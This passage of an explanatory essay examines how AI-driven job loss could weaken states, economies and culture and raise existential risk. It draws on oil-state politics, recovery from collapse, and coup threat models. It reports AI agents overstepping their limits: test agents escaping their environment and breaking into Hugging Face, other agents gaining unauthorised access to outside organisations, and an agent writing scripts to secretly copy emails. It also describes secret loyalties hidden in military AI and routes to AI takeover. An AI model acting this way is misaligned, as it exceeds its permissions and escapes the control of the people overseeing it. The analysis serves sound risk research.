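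Moral ideas and wealth may have improved how states treat people as much as states' need for their citizens did. The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives three reasons for the improvement: the moral ideas of the Enlightenment, the money and technology to help the poor, and the advantage a state gained from having free and educated citizens. AI would remove only the third, and it would add to the money available. Governments also support many people who have no leverage of their own, such as those too disabled to work, but these people have relatives and sympathisers who do. If AI did nearly all the work, few people would have enough leverage to help others in this way.

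Governments also need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. In the Philippines in 1986, President Marcos fell after part of the army turned against him and huge crowds gathered to protect the rebels. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this check on rulers. Rulers could use surveillance to find the organisers of a protest before it began, and could use autonomous weapons against crowds that soldiers might refuse to fire on because their relatives were there.

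### Why would anyone hand over control?

People would probably hand over control in small steps, most of which would seem sensible at the time. Drago and Laine imagine a company in 2030 that can buy an AI system to do a junior employee's job for $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the employee costs. Most firms would first hire fewer beginners, then lay off staff in the next recession, then cut managers in the same way as the systems improved. Eventually, some boards might find that their company did better without a human chief executive, though Drago and Laine call this stage their most speculative. They expect regulation, unions and cautious managers to slow the process.

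At first, the people adopting AI would gain power. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes politicians who win elections with the help of AI advisers and financial firms whose AI beats human traders. Their success makes rivals copy them. Later, a board might try to overrule its AI and see the share price fall because the AI had the better strategy. The board would still be legally in charge, but overruling the AI would cost the company more each year.

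States could face the same pressure from military rivals. Drago and Laine cite *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), as do Kulveit and colleagues. It argues that competition between states partly determines how they treat their people. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron was common enough to arm many ordinary men, and power became more widely shared. On this view, a technology that let a state win wars without its people would tend to concentrate power again.

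But regulation can keep humans in jobs that competition would otherwise eliminate. Airlines could save money by flying with one pilot, yet large passenger jets still carry two because regulators require it. No airline loses customers by obeying, since its competitors have to obey too. Similar rules could keep humans in important jobs within a country. They would be harder to maintain between countries, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more money a rule costs firms, the harder they will try to get around it.

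Workers might get little warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for years as AI takes over more tasks, because people become more valuable in the tasks that remain. Wages then collapse shortly before AI can do every task. Rising pay would therefore be poor evidence that people's position was safe.

People could start to lose control even while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. The humans in these teams might let the AI judge what matters, so that the teams' work comes to reflect values that people working alone would not have chosen. If the teams are also faster and cheaper, they will outcompete people working alone, and more of the economy's important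 work will drift away from what people value, a change that employment figures would not show.

### How losing influence in one place could weaken it elsewhere

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state, the economy and culture may not reliably correct each other. If firms stop serving people, voters can elect a government that taxes or regulates them, but firms can also influence government and culture. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profited from replacing workers could do the same to keep the practice legal.

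Attempts to fix one system can also make people rely more on another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People are no longer poor, but they now depend on the state for everything, which gives it leverage over them. They also lose the leverage they had when the state depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution can work, but only if the state continues to serve people, which is one of the things in doubt.

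They also make a less familiar argument about culture, in which they include beliefs and customs as well as art. Ideas used to need people to spread them. An ideology that ruined the communities that believed in it tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful a lasting ideology could be. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves, so a harmful idea might keep spreading even if it destroyed the people who held it.

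AI systems can help a pattern of behaviour persist even though nobody designed it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example that did little harm. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and companies trained later models on data that included this text. Unrelated models will now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

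People may also fail to notice cultural losses. A person who loses a job or a vote knows it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture is different because it shapes what people want, so people whose tastes AI had slowly changed would feel that they were getting what they liked. This is plausible but hard to test, because surveys that find people content would not count against it. Measures that don't depend on how people feel would help, such as the share of popular books, films and news that people still create, which Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking.

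The weak point in this argument is its assumption that when people lose influence in one system, they will lose it in the others too. People start with a great deal of influence over all three systems, and they could use their strength in one to defend their position in the others. Kulveit and colleagues answer that firms, governments and media all have an incentive to replace people at the same time, so people can't rely on any one system to protect their influence in the rest. That reply is convincing if all three automate at a similar speed. If governments were still run by people twenty years after most firms had automated, voters would have a long time to act. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out the resistance people would put up along the way.

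### Do oil states show what would happen?

Some governments already get most of their revenue from owning something valuable rather than from their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states. Oil provides about 75 percent of the Saudi government's revenue, according to Drago and Laine. They think AI could put many more governments in this position. In what they call the intelligence curse, powerful organisations that get their income from AI lose their reason to invest in people.

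The intelligence curse is named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and govern worse than other countries. A government funded by taxes on wages benefits when its citizens are educated and healthy, because they earn more, while one funded by oil needs only enough roads, ports and workers to extract it. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil eventually runs out and always needs some human workers.

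Drago and Laine apply this argument to teaching. A state pays for schools partly because educated children become productive taxpayers, and it would lose that reason if their work were no longer needed. Many people think teaching is safe from automation because parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine accept that parents may well want them, but argue that somebody still has to pay for the schools.

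Research on oil supports parts of this comparison. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. This is partly reassuring, because many of the companies building the most advanced AI are in established democracies.

Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was desperately poor in the 1970s, when the rulers in their study took power. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, one of the fastest declines in the world. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

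Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy off the population with hospitals and schools, while rulers who feel safe keep the money. Oman's sultan, for example, came to power in 1970 during a serious rebellion. If they are right, even the generous oil states were responding to a kind of leverage, which people in an automated economy may lose. Drago and Laine argue that AI surveillance and drones would make revolt much less of a threat.

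Scholars disagree about whether oil causes autocracy. Many oil-rich autocracies, including those in the Gulf, were autocratic before they discovered oil. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over as much as two centuries, instead of comparing oil states with other states, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross re-examined the data in 2014 and found that oil did hinder democracy from about 1980. They think this changed because governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had taken much of the profit.

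If Andersen and Ross are right, the political harm comes from the state having income that it doesn't need to collect from its citizens. Taxes on AI companies, which some people hope will solve the AI problem, could then cause the same harm, because they would provide this kind of income. But Thad Dunning has argued that oil money can also help democracy in very unequal countries, because the rich have less to fear from voters when the government can pay for schools and hospitals without taxing them. Profits from AI might ease this conflict between the rich and other voters in the same way.

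Norway is the usual counterexample. About 30 percent of its government's revenue comes from oil, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, yet it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. Drago and Laine think few countries could copy it. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that when Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a critical press.

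Norway shows that good institutions can survive great oil wealth, but it is much weaker evidence about a world that does not need workers, because most Norwegian adults have jobs. They still pay most of the taxes and could bring the country to a halt by refusing to work. No oil state shows what happens when a government needs nothing from its people, because even the worst-governed ones need human soldiers.

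Drago and Laine say that the intelligence curse will be taking hold when a country's mix of government revenue starts to resemble an oil state's. One sign to watch is the share that comes from taxes on company profits, which averaged 11.5 percent in rich countries in 2022. A rise in that share would show that governments depended less on workers, but not that they had begun to neglect them.

### Why income support would not be enough

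Whittlestone worries that people without work could lose control of the resources they need. Extreme job displacement would be a catastrophic risk even without unrest, because the economy might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that keep people alive.

Kulveit and colleagues use prices to explain how people in a rich economy could go without food. Suppose a farm can earn $1,000 an acre by growing wheat, and a company offers $10,000 an acre to build a data centre there. If the owner sells and enough others do the same, food becomes expensive, even though computing, entertainment and medicines may be almost free. People whose income did not keep up with the price of land and energy would then struggle to afford food. Kulveit and colleagues call this absolute disempowerment, in contrast to relative disempowerment, in which people live well but their share of influence shrinks.

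A universal basic income would solve the problem of prices only while it stayed high enough, and people without leverage could not make sure that it did. Oman's people, for example, gained schools, hospitals and much longer lives without gaining political power. The country remained an absolute monarchy, so a later ruler could take away what an earlier one had given.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, described life under such a system in an interview with 80,000 Hours published in January 2026. If a government payment is people's only income, they can get ahead only by persuading the government to pay their group more. He expects many citizens to become full-time activists because they feel they have no choice. They might also have to compete with simulated beings for resources. The resources that support one person might be enough to run millions of simulated beings that seem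 more deserving, and supporting "legacy" humans could come to look irresponsible. This possibility depends on people or governments coming to believe that simulated beings matter morally, which is far from certain.

For this reason, Whittlestone suggests judging some jobs by the power that comes with them. A society that wanted humans in general to keep control might have a very good reason to protect a civil servant's job over a shop assistant's, but it would have little reason to do so if it cared only about individual workers.

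### Would votes and property protect people?

People who lose their jobs can still vote. A party that promised to spend more on food and housing and less on data centres ought to do well if most voters were poor. Many people already vote without paying much tax. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz recalls Mitt Romney's complaint during the 2012 presidential campaign about the 47 percent of Americans who paid no income tax. Mowshowitz shares the general worry about gradual disempowerment but doubts that the link between taxes and representation matters much. He thinks ordinary people's limited influence comes from what they could do if the government ignored them, such as striking, rebelling or not turning up to work. AI would weaken those threats whether or not people paid tax.

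Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to have less effect on what governments do. Ministers might ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and other AI systems might carry the laws out. Britain's monarchy shows that formal power can outlast real power by centuries. The government still acts in the King's name, and bills need his assent to become law, but he has no practical say in what they contain.

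The history of the monarchy also gives reason to doubt that humans would lose control gradually. Kings noticed that they were losing power, and some fought to keep it. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, and a court had him beheaded in 1649. James II fled abroad in 1688 after an invasion that many of his own subjects supported. Later monarchs gave up power peacefully in part because they knew what had happened to the ones who resisted. If human voters are in the position of those kings, the change might involve open conflict, which would look more like a traditional AI takeover than a gradual one.

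Property might protect people better than votes. Humans own the companies, land and computers, and AI systems own nothing. If AI made the economy ten times larger, someone with a modest pension fund could become rich without working. Retired people already live without working, and they have a lot of political influence because they vote in large numbers. Since 2011, British governments have usually raised the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5 percent, which is a better guarantee than most workers have.

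The comparison with pensioners is only partly fair because pensioners live in a society that still needs people. Most of them worked for decades, and the workers who now pay for their pensions expect to receive pensions too. Their children serve in the police and the army. A government that abandoned pensioners would anger people it needs. If nobody worked, this protection would disappear. People who lived entirely on investments would also find it harder to recover from losing them, because they could not earn more by working.

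Ownership is also very uneven. The poorer half of American households owns only about 2.5 percent of the country's household wealth, so a tenfold rise in share prices would do little for most of them. Choosing the right assets is also difficult. Beren Millidge, cited by Kulveit and colleagues, points out that the English landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the country's wealth and still lost power to factory owners, because new industries grew much faster than rents from land. Similarly, an ordinary saver might hold shares in today's large companies while the gains go to new companies that have not yet sold shares to the public.

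The researcher Matthew Barnett sees the same history as a reason for calm. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper (2025), he observed that people don't generally regret the aristocracy's decline, and asked whether a peaceful loss of human power might also be good from an impartial point of view. Aristocrats did mostly remain comfortable, but their power went to other humans, many of whom used it to build a society that was better for nearly everyone. Whether power would be equally valuable in the hands of AI systems depends on what they would do with it, and perhaps on whether they have experiences at all. Barnett is still concerned about wages, and Drago and Laine quote his guess of a roughly one-in-three chance that human wages will fall below what people need to survive before 2045.

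### Could AI that obeys its users prevent this?

Tom Davidson, who studies how a small group could use AI to seize power, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that well-aligned AI would remove much of the danger. An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what its developers or users intend. People could ask such systems where current policies were leading and change course if they disliked the answer. They could also have AI invest their money and argue for their interests, which would help them keep up with everyone else's AI. Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to do so might be a serious mistake.

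Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each AI system with its owner would not be enough. In a hypothetical case, ten shipping companies would each prefer to keep human managers, but only if the other nine do too, because the only company to keep them would go bankrupt. Each company asks its honest AI what to do, and each AI correctly answers that it should replace its managers before another company does. All ten companies end up with a result that none of them wanted, even though no AI disobeyed its owner.

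The ten companies would do better if they could make a binding agreement, and AI might help them negotiate one and check that everyone keeps it. Davidson's case is strong if AI improves cooperation at least as fast as it intensifies competition. Drago and Laine instead expect AI to replace workers before it produces new ways of cooperating, though they give little evidence for that order. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI representatives for ordinary people as one remedy, so they too think obedient AI can be of some use.

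The risk also depends on whom the AI obeys. A tax authority's AI would presumably serve the tax authority, and a company's AI would serve the company. A government's AI might refuse to help someone weaken the government. People would then be safe only if the institutions serve people. If AI systems instead serve whoever runs the institutions, a president or chief executive could gain enormous personal power.

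### Who would end up in control, and could people take it back?

Under that last possibility, most of humanity would lose power, but the owners of AI companies or the leaders of a few states might keep it. Drago and Laine describe a permanent aristocracy in which a family is powerful because an uncle once worked at OpenAI. Such a world could still be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever change it, but this danger is different from all humans losing power to AI. Kulveit and colleagues think that even the owners could eventually lose control, because the AI-run economy would become too fast and complicated for them to direct.

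Estimates of the danger vary widely. Davidson guesses that an existential catastrophe from gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as one from misaligned AI or from an extreme concentration of human power. The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gives a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually give up control and die out as a result. Duvenaud gives a 70 to 80 percent chance that humanity will lose much of what it values by 2100, though his figure is not limited to gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain. None of these numbers comes from a checkable model, and such wide disagreement among people who have studied the problem suggests that the evidence is inconclusive.

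The premise with the least support is that people could never regain their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Depending heavily on AI does not meet that definition, just as depending on a water supply does not make a city powerless.

People who wanted to stop relying on AI would need citizens who still knew how to run a ministry or a power grid without it, or who could learn in time. They would also need police and soldiers, whether human or AI, who would let them try. And they would have to accept that their country would be poorer and weaker for a while, while rival countries kept using AI. All of this would probably be possible ten years after AI took over most work, but it might not be after two generations in which nobody had practised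 these skills.

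## How could weakened institutions lead to societal collapse or an AI takeover?

In the last link of the four-link chain, governments have become too weak to stop disasters they could once have stopped. Society might break down and never recover, AI systems might seize power, or a small group of people might seize it with AI's help. These disasters would unfold faster than gradual disempowerment, which could happen while every hospital and power station kept working.

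### Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040

According to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI could make society so fragile that an event it would once have survived destroys it for good. In this scenario, many ordinary AI systems each damage one part of society, and the damage spreads because the parts depend on one another. Society only partly recovers from each blow, so it is a little weaker when the next one comes. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which one superintelligent AI causes the catastrophe abruptly, as in Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that takes over the resources humanity needs because its only goal is to make paperclips.

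Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with an imagined 2040, in which four problems have grown up side by side before a fifth event brings everything down:

1. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Few new jobs have appeared, because AI systems also maintain and improve themselves. Universal basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. The richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth, and the United States and China lead separate economic blocs.
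2. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made reasoned public debate almost impossible. People cannot even be sure that a message from a friend is real.
3. Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens constantly. People censor themselves and trust their governments less.
4. Criminals have taken control of huge numbers of household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks, each time with more skill.
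5. An AI-driven cyberattack then disables power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation make it hard for them to cooperate, and AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In this scenario, the attack that cuts off power on three continents could happen without any job losses, and it would wreck the economy even if everyone had been in work the day before. The earlier economic damage affects what happens next, because markets are already unstable, people have few savings to live on, and many of them have no reason to believe that the government is on their side.

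Two blackouts in New York suggest how much weakened institutions could matter. The city stayed calm when the power failed in November 1965, but when it failed again in July 1977, looters damaged more than 1,600 shops and the police arrested over 3,700 people. Unemployment was much higher in 1977, and the city had laid off thousands of police officers two years earlier because it was nearly bankrupt. The comparison is imperfect, since the second blackout began on a hot night after shopkeepers had gone home. The city survived both blackouts, and engineers restored the power within about a day each time.

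If engineers made power grids hard to attack, they would prevent the catastrophe Kasirzadeh describes, regardless of job losses. She could answer that a fragile society would eventually fall to some other trigger, such as a pandemic. That is plausible, but it makes her hypothesis hard to test. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her model is too complex to predict anything. She replies that the world really is this complex, and that researchers should run simulations and watch for signs that society is approaching a critical threshold. But she doesn't say where the thresholds are. Until someone finds them, nobody can use the hypothesis to predict whether losing 10 percent of jobs, or even 40 percent, would bring society close to collapse.

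### Two other models

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) explains in more detail how one harm could worsen another. A polycrisis is a set of crises that together do more damage than they would separately. For example, unemployment and disinformation might each do 10 units of harm alone but 50 together, because each leaves society less able to deal with the other.

In the model, unemployment matters because it can weaken the state. Bales draws on Peter Turchin, who studies why societies become unstable, and on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. In this account, as inequality rises, more people try to join the elite than there are places for. Some of those who fail try to overthrow the people at the top, with support from others whom inequality has alienated, and the conflict weakens the government. If this theory is right, the young graduates whom AI may be shutting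 out of professional careers could become more politically dangerous than you would expect from their numbers.

Bales describes three other ways AI could weaken society's response to danger. Dealing with AI-assisted attacks could use up money and staff, much as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people could buy protection from the harm and so have less reason to prevent it. Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what the problem is.

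Bales claims only that this path is plausible enough to study. He compares studying it to NASA planning for ways a space mission could fail without proving that any of them will happen. He deliberately leaves out good outcomes, such as AI improving defences against hackers more than it helps the hackers. He also acknowledges that one harm can reduce another. For example, a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation. The paper therefore describes what could follow if the harms mostly worsen each other.

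Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in chaos, whereas someone or something is firmly in control in all three of the main outcomes Bales considers. A few people, companies or states might hold almost all power, control might gradually pass to AI systems that nobody can direct, or AI systems might deliberately take over. Bales mentions only briefly that a weakened society would also be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war.

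*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) contains flowcharts for six kinds of catastrophe. In one, companies use capable AI widely, AI displaces human workers, and people lose their autonomy because they can no longer afford what they need to survive. This is close to the direct route from lost jobs to catastrophe. The flowchart for a sudden loss of control starts with a superintelligent AI and does not involve jobs. In another, an AI race between states raises tension and leads to war.

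None of Chin's flowcharts follows the four-link chain. Chin mentions that mass unemployment could cause political instability and societal breakdown, but only as an example of an indirect effect. He also accepts that real risks interact. Chin, Kasirzadeh and Bales assign no probabilities to the paths they describe, so their papers make the chain coherent but give little basis for judging how worried to be.

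### Would a collapse be permanent?

Civilisations have fallen many times without ending humanity. Around 1200 BC, the palace states of Greece and several kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean fell within a few decades. They had traded heavily with one another and relied on metals from far away to make bronze. The Greeks stopped writing for roughly four centuries, then adopted a new alphabet and later produced the works of Homer and Plato.

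In reply to this objection, Kasirzadeh argues that today's world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a collapse could reach everywhere, but a global collapse need not be permanent. World output fell by about 3 percent in 2020 and recovered the next year, and global connections sped up the recovery. Scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and companies elsewhere had working vaccines before the end of the year.

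*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats failed recovery as a separate step that needs its own argument, because evidence that AI could cause terrible disruption does not show that people would be unable to rebuild. They could recover without restoring today's institutions or technology, as long as they kept or regained the capacity for a viable human future.

In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez examined whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction. She defined collapse as the loss of nearly all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport and government for more than six months. She thinks extinction would be exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died but buildings and roads survived, very unlikely if 90 percent died and a nuclear winter followed, and fairly unlikely if 99.99 percent died, leaving 800,000 people.

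Survivors could live on leftover food and supplies for somewhere between a year and a decade while they learned to farm and fish. Many people would not have to learn, because between one and two billion already live by subsistence farming. Survivors would also be scattered, so a drought that killed one group would spare others. If there are *n* separate groups and each has a probability *q* of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is *q* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *qⁿ*. Rodriguez applies this to 8 million survivors and assumes, very pessimistically, that each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out:

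| How the 8 million survivors are divided | Chance that all of them die out |
|---|---|
| 800 groups of 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 groups of 100,000 | 45% |
| 8 groups of 1 million | 92% |

The last two results require a group of 100,000 or a million people to be almost certain to die out, which Rodriguez finds hard to believe. The calculation also assumes that the groups' fates are unrelated, so the true risk would be higher if they all faced the same disease or cold weather. She guesses that the population would have to fall to between 8,000 and 80,000 people before extinction became more likely than not.

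Rodriguez also disagrees with Kasirzadeh about how fragile a connected world is. She reports that some academics expect civilisation to collapse if half the population dies, because modern supply chains are efficient but brittle. But she and most of the experts she consulted thought essential services would keep running in at least some places.

Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, report that Rodriguez's work found recovery more likely than people tend to expect, and that as few as 300 survivors might be able to repopulate the world. Her conclusions are tentative, and she based some of them on only a few hours of reading and interviews. She also left out Ord's two existential outcomes in which people survive, inescapable tyranny and permanent collapse. A second industrial revolution could be harder than the first because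 people have already used up much of the easily reached coal and oil, but survivors would inherit refined metals, libraries and the knowledge that electricity and vaccines are possible.

Mass unemployment alone wouldn't kill enough people to cause extinction, so the wars at the end of Kasirzadeh's scenario would have to kill almost everyone. For a collapse to be permanent, something would have to stop the survivors from rebuilding, and she doesn't say what.

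How much job losses could add to existential risk depends partly on how likely a collapse is to be permanent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large attack on power grids has a 10 percent chance of happening and would then have a 1 percent chance of bringing down civilisation, and that one such collapse in ten is permanent. The existential risk is 1 in 10,000. If mass unemployment made civilisation five times as likely to collapse after the attack, the risk would rise to 1 in 2,000. If only one collapse in a thousand were permanent, both risks would be a hundred times smaller.

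Research on recovery is much less reassuring about an AI takeover, because hostile AI systems, unlike a drought, might search for survivors. The main reason to expect some scattered groups to survive a disaster is that it may destroy one group without reaching the others. This would no longer hold if AI systems were searching for all of them.

### How weak oversight could make a takeover more likely

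An AI takeover would require AI systems that pursue power against their developers' wishes and are capable enough to get it, but it would not require society to collapse first. Bales sees reasons to doubt both conditions, and to expect that people with their own AI tools could resist. But he thinks those reasons are weaker in a society already in crisis. An economic shock could contribute in several ways.

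Weaker regulators might carry out fewer checks before companies release a model. Suppose a company, an independent laboratory and a regulator each test a model, and each has a one-in-five chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it in 0.8 percent of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Without the regulator, the figure is 4 percent, five times as high. In practice their mistakes are probably related, because testers tend to use similar methods. Losing a regulator that only repeated the company's own tests would do little harm.

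Authorities with too few staff would also respond more slowly when something went wrong. The stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010 shows how fast automated systems can fail. Chin recounts that trading algorithms helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American shares, and that prices recovered within half an hour. The recovery began after an exchange's software automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, a safeguard that had to be in place before the crash. Regulators later extended automatic pauses to individual shares, but an understaffed agency may put off technical work of this kind.

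Mass unemployment could intensify competition between states. A government facing it might see AI as its best hope of economic growth and fear falling behind a rival. It would then hesitate to hold back a model for safety testing if it expected the rival not to wait. Economic blocs like the ones Kasirzadeh imagines would make it harder for the two governments to agree on a common delay. However, an economic crash could slow AI development in both countries.

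Governments in crisis might also let AI take over some of their own work. In 2013, Michigan introduced software that decided whether people had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently, and cut many of the staff who had handled claims. The state later reviewed about 22,000 accusations that the software had made without human involvement and found that 93 percent were wrong. The software was much simpler than today's AI, and the state took nearly two years to stop using it this way. A government with millions of new claims to process could easily give wider powers to far more capable systems.

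As Bales points out, AI systems that already hold some power need less ability to take over. An AI that ran the tax office or the army, for example, would not have to hack into it. People would also find it harder to switch off a system that paid their benefits. But AI could instead make a struggling government more effective and help it oversee AI companies.

How much oversight matters depends on how difficult advanced AI is to control. If developers can easily make AI systems do what they intend, weak oversight will rarely lead to a takeover. If nobody can, and a system becomes superintelligent within days, even a well-funded regulator will probably fail. Oversight matters most if controlling AI is possible but expensive, because companies are then tempted to skip the work.

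### What AI agents did in 2026

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) repeatedly got into outside computer systems without permission. In the best-known case, which began on 11 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI called this an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to pass the test.

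*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. British researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents in deliberately permissive tests that involved real outside systems, according to *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026).

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November that these were already significant losses of control. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents in this sense for several days in July. But the company regained control, whereas nobody could after an existential loss of control. OpenAI's account also gives no sign that the agents sought power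 for its own sake.

Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an internal research prototype, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. A regulator that inspected only products ready for release would have missed them, so regulators would also need to know what companies are testing in private.

It would also have to act fast. The break-in was over by 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not notice unusual activity on its own systems until 19 July. OpenAI has more resources than almost any government agency, yet it took more than a week to find out what its agents had done.

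Some dangerous AI behaviour leaves no victim to report it. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them. Investigators would find such a case only by reading records of the agent's work. The number of cases would also slow them down. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of episodes. A regulator with 100 investigators, each examining one episode a day, would need 200 working days to examine 20,000 episodes.

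Authorities did respond. About a dozen states, including California, are suing OpenAI over its alleged lack of safety measures, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. The European Union's AI Office sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were not enough. But news of those questions came three months after the Hugging Face break-in, and lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers the incidents at all. A jobs crisis did not cause this slow response, but one could make such delays worse.

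Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would resemble the cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario but fall far short of an existential catastrophe, since $500 billion of damage is less than half a percent of annual world output.

False alarms could also waste time that governments need for real emergencies. In November, Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, told Fox News that an unnamed contact in the technology industry blamed superintelligence for failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the agency that runs American air traffic control. Mullin was almost certain the failures were not cyberattacks, and investigators traced them to ordinary faults, such as a software bug. In a country that no longer trusted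 its officials, many people might not have accepted that explanation.

### Could a few people seize power with AI?

A crisis could also help a small group take over a country with AI systems that obey them perfectly, a danger that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analysed in 2025. Today, anyone who wants to seize power needs many helpers, who can refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to parliament moved slowly and avoided using force. Lawmakers got inside and voted down the decree within hours.

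Davidson and his co-authors think that advanced AI could remove this protection:

- A head of government or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup after the army had deployed them.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion and designing weapons.

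An economic shock could make each of these easier, though none of them requires unemployment. A government short of money has a reason to replace soldiers and officials with cheaper machines. A regulator without experts cannot search a model for secret loyalties. A state that fears losing an AI race might keep its best systems secret and let only a few people control them.

Crises also get people used to emergency rule. As unemployment soared in Germany after 1930, chancellors who had no majority in parliament governed by presidential decree. Hitler became chancellor legally in January 1933, and within a month he used the same emergency power to suspend civil liberties.

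Established democracies have usually withstood economic crises, as Greece and Spain did after 2008, but Chile did not. Its army overthrew President Salvador Allende in September 1973, during an economic crisis with runaway inflation, and ended 46 years of democratic rule. Chin uses the coup as an analogy for an AI takeover because it was sudden and hard to reverse. Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44 percent six months before the coup, but popular support was little help once the army turned against him.

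AI could also make coups harder. If developers built military systems to refuse illegal orders, a general could not make them obey through the persuasion or threats that might work on soldiers. This safeguard would depend on who chose the systems' instructions and whether anyone else could check those instructions.

Chile's dictatorship lasted 17 years. It ended after General Pinochet lost a referendum in 1988 and the other commanders refused to give him the emergency powers he wanted. A ruler whose forces were obedient machines would not face such a refusal, so a dictatorship that relied on AI might last much longer or even become permanent.

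But the ruler might not stay in charge. To carry out the coup, the plotters would have to give AI systems real power, and they would have few human allies to help control those systems. If the systems had different goals from the plotters, the coup could become an AI takeover.

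## Could public anger over job losses make AI safer instead?

In the four-link chain, public anger is part of the damage. But people angry about losing work to AI might also get their governments to restrain AI companies, and the economic shock would then lower existential risk. This would take a backlash (organised public or political opposition to AI, peaceful or violent) strong enough to change policy, and the new policy would have to affect dangerous AI systems as well as jobs.

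By the end of 2026, the United States had a strong backlash against AI but no mass unemployment from it. Much of the anger was about data centres.

### Would people just watch?

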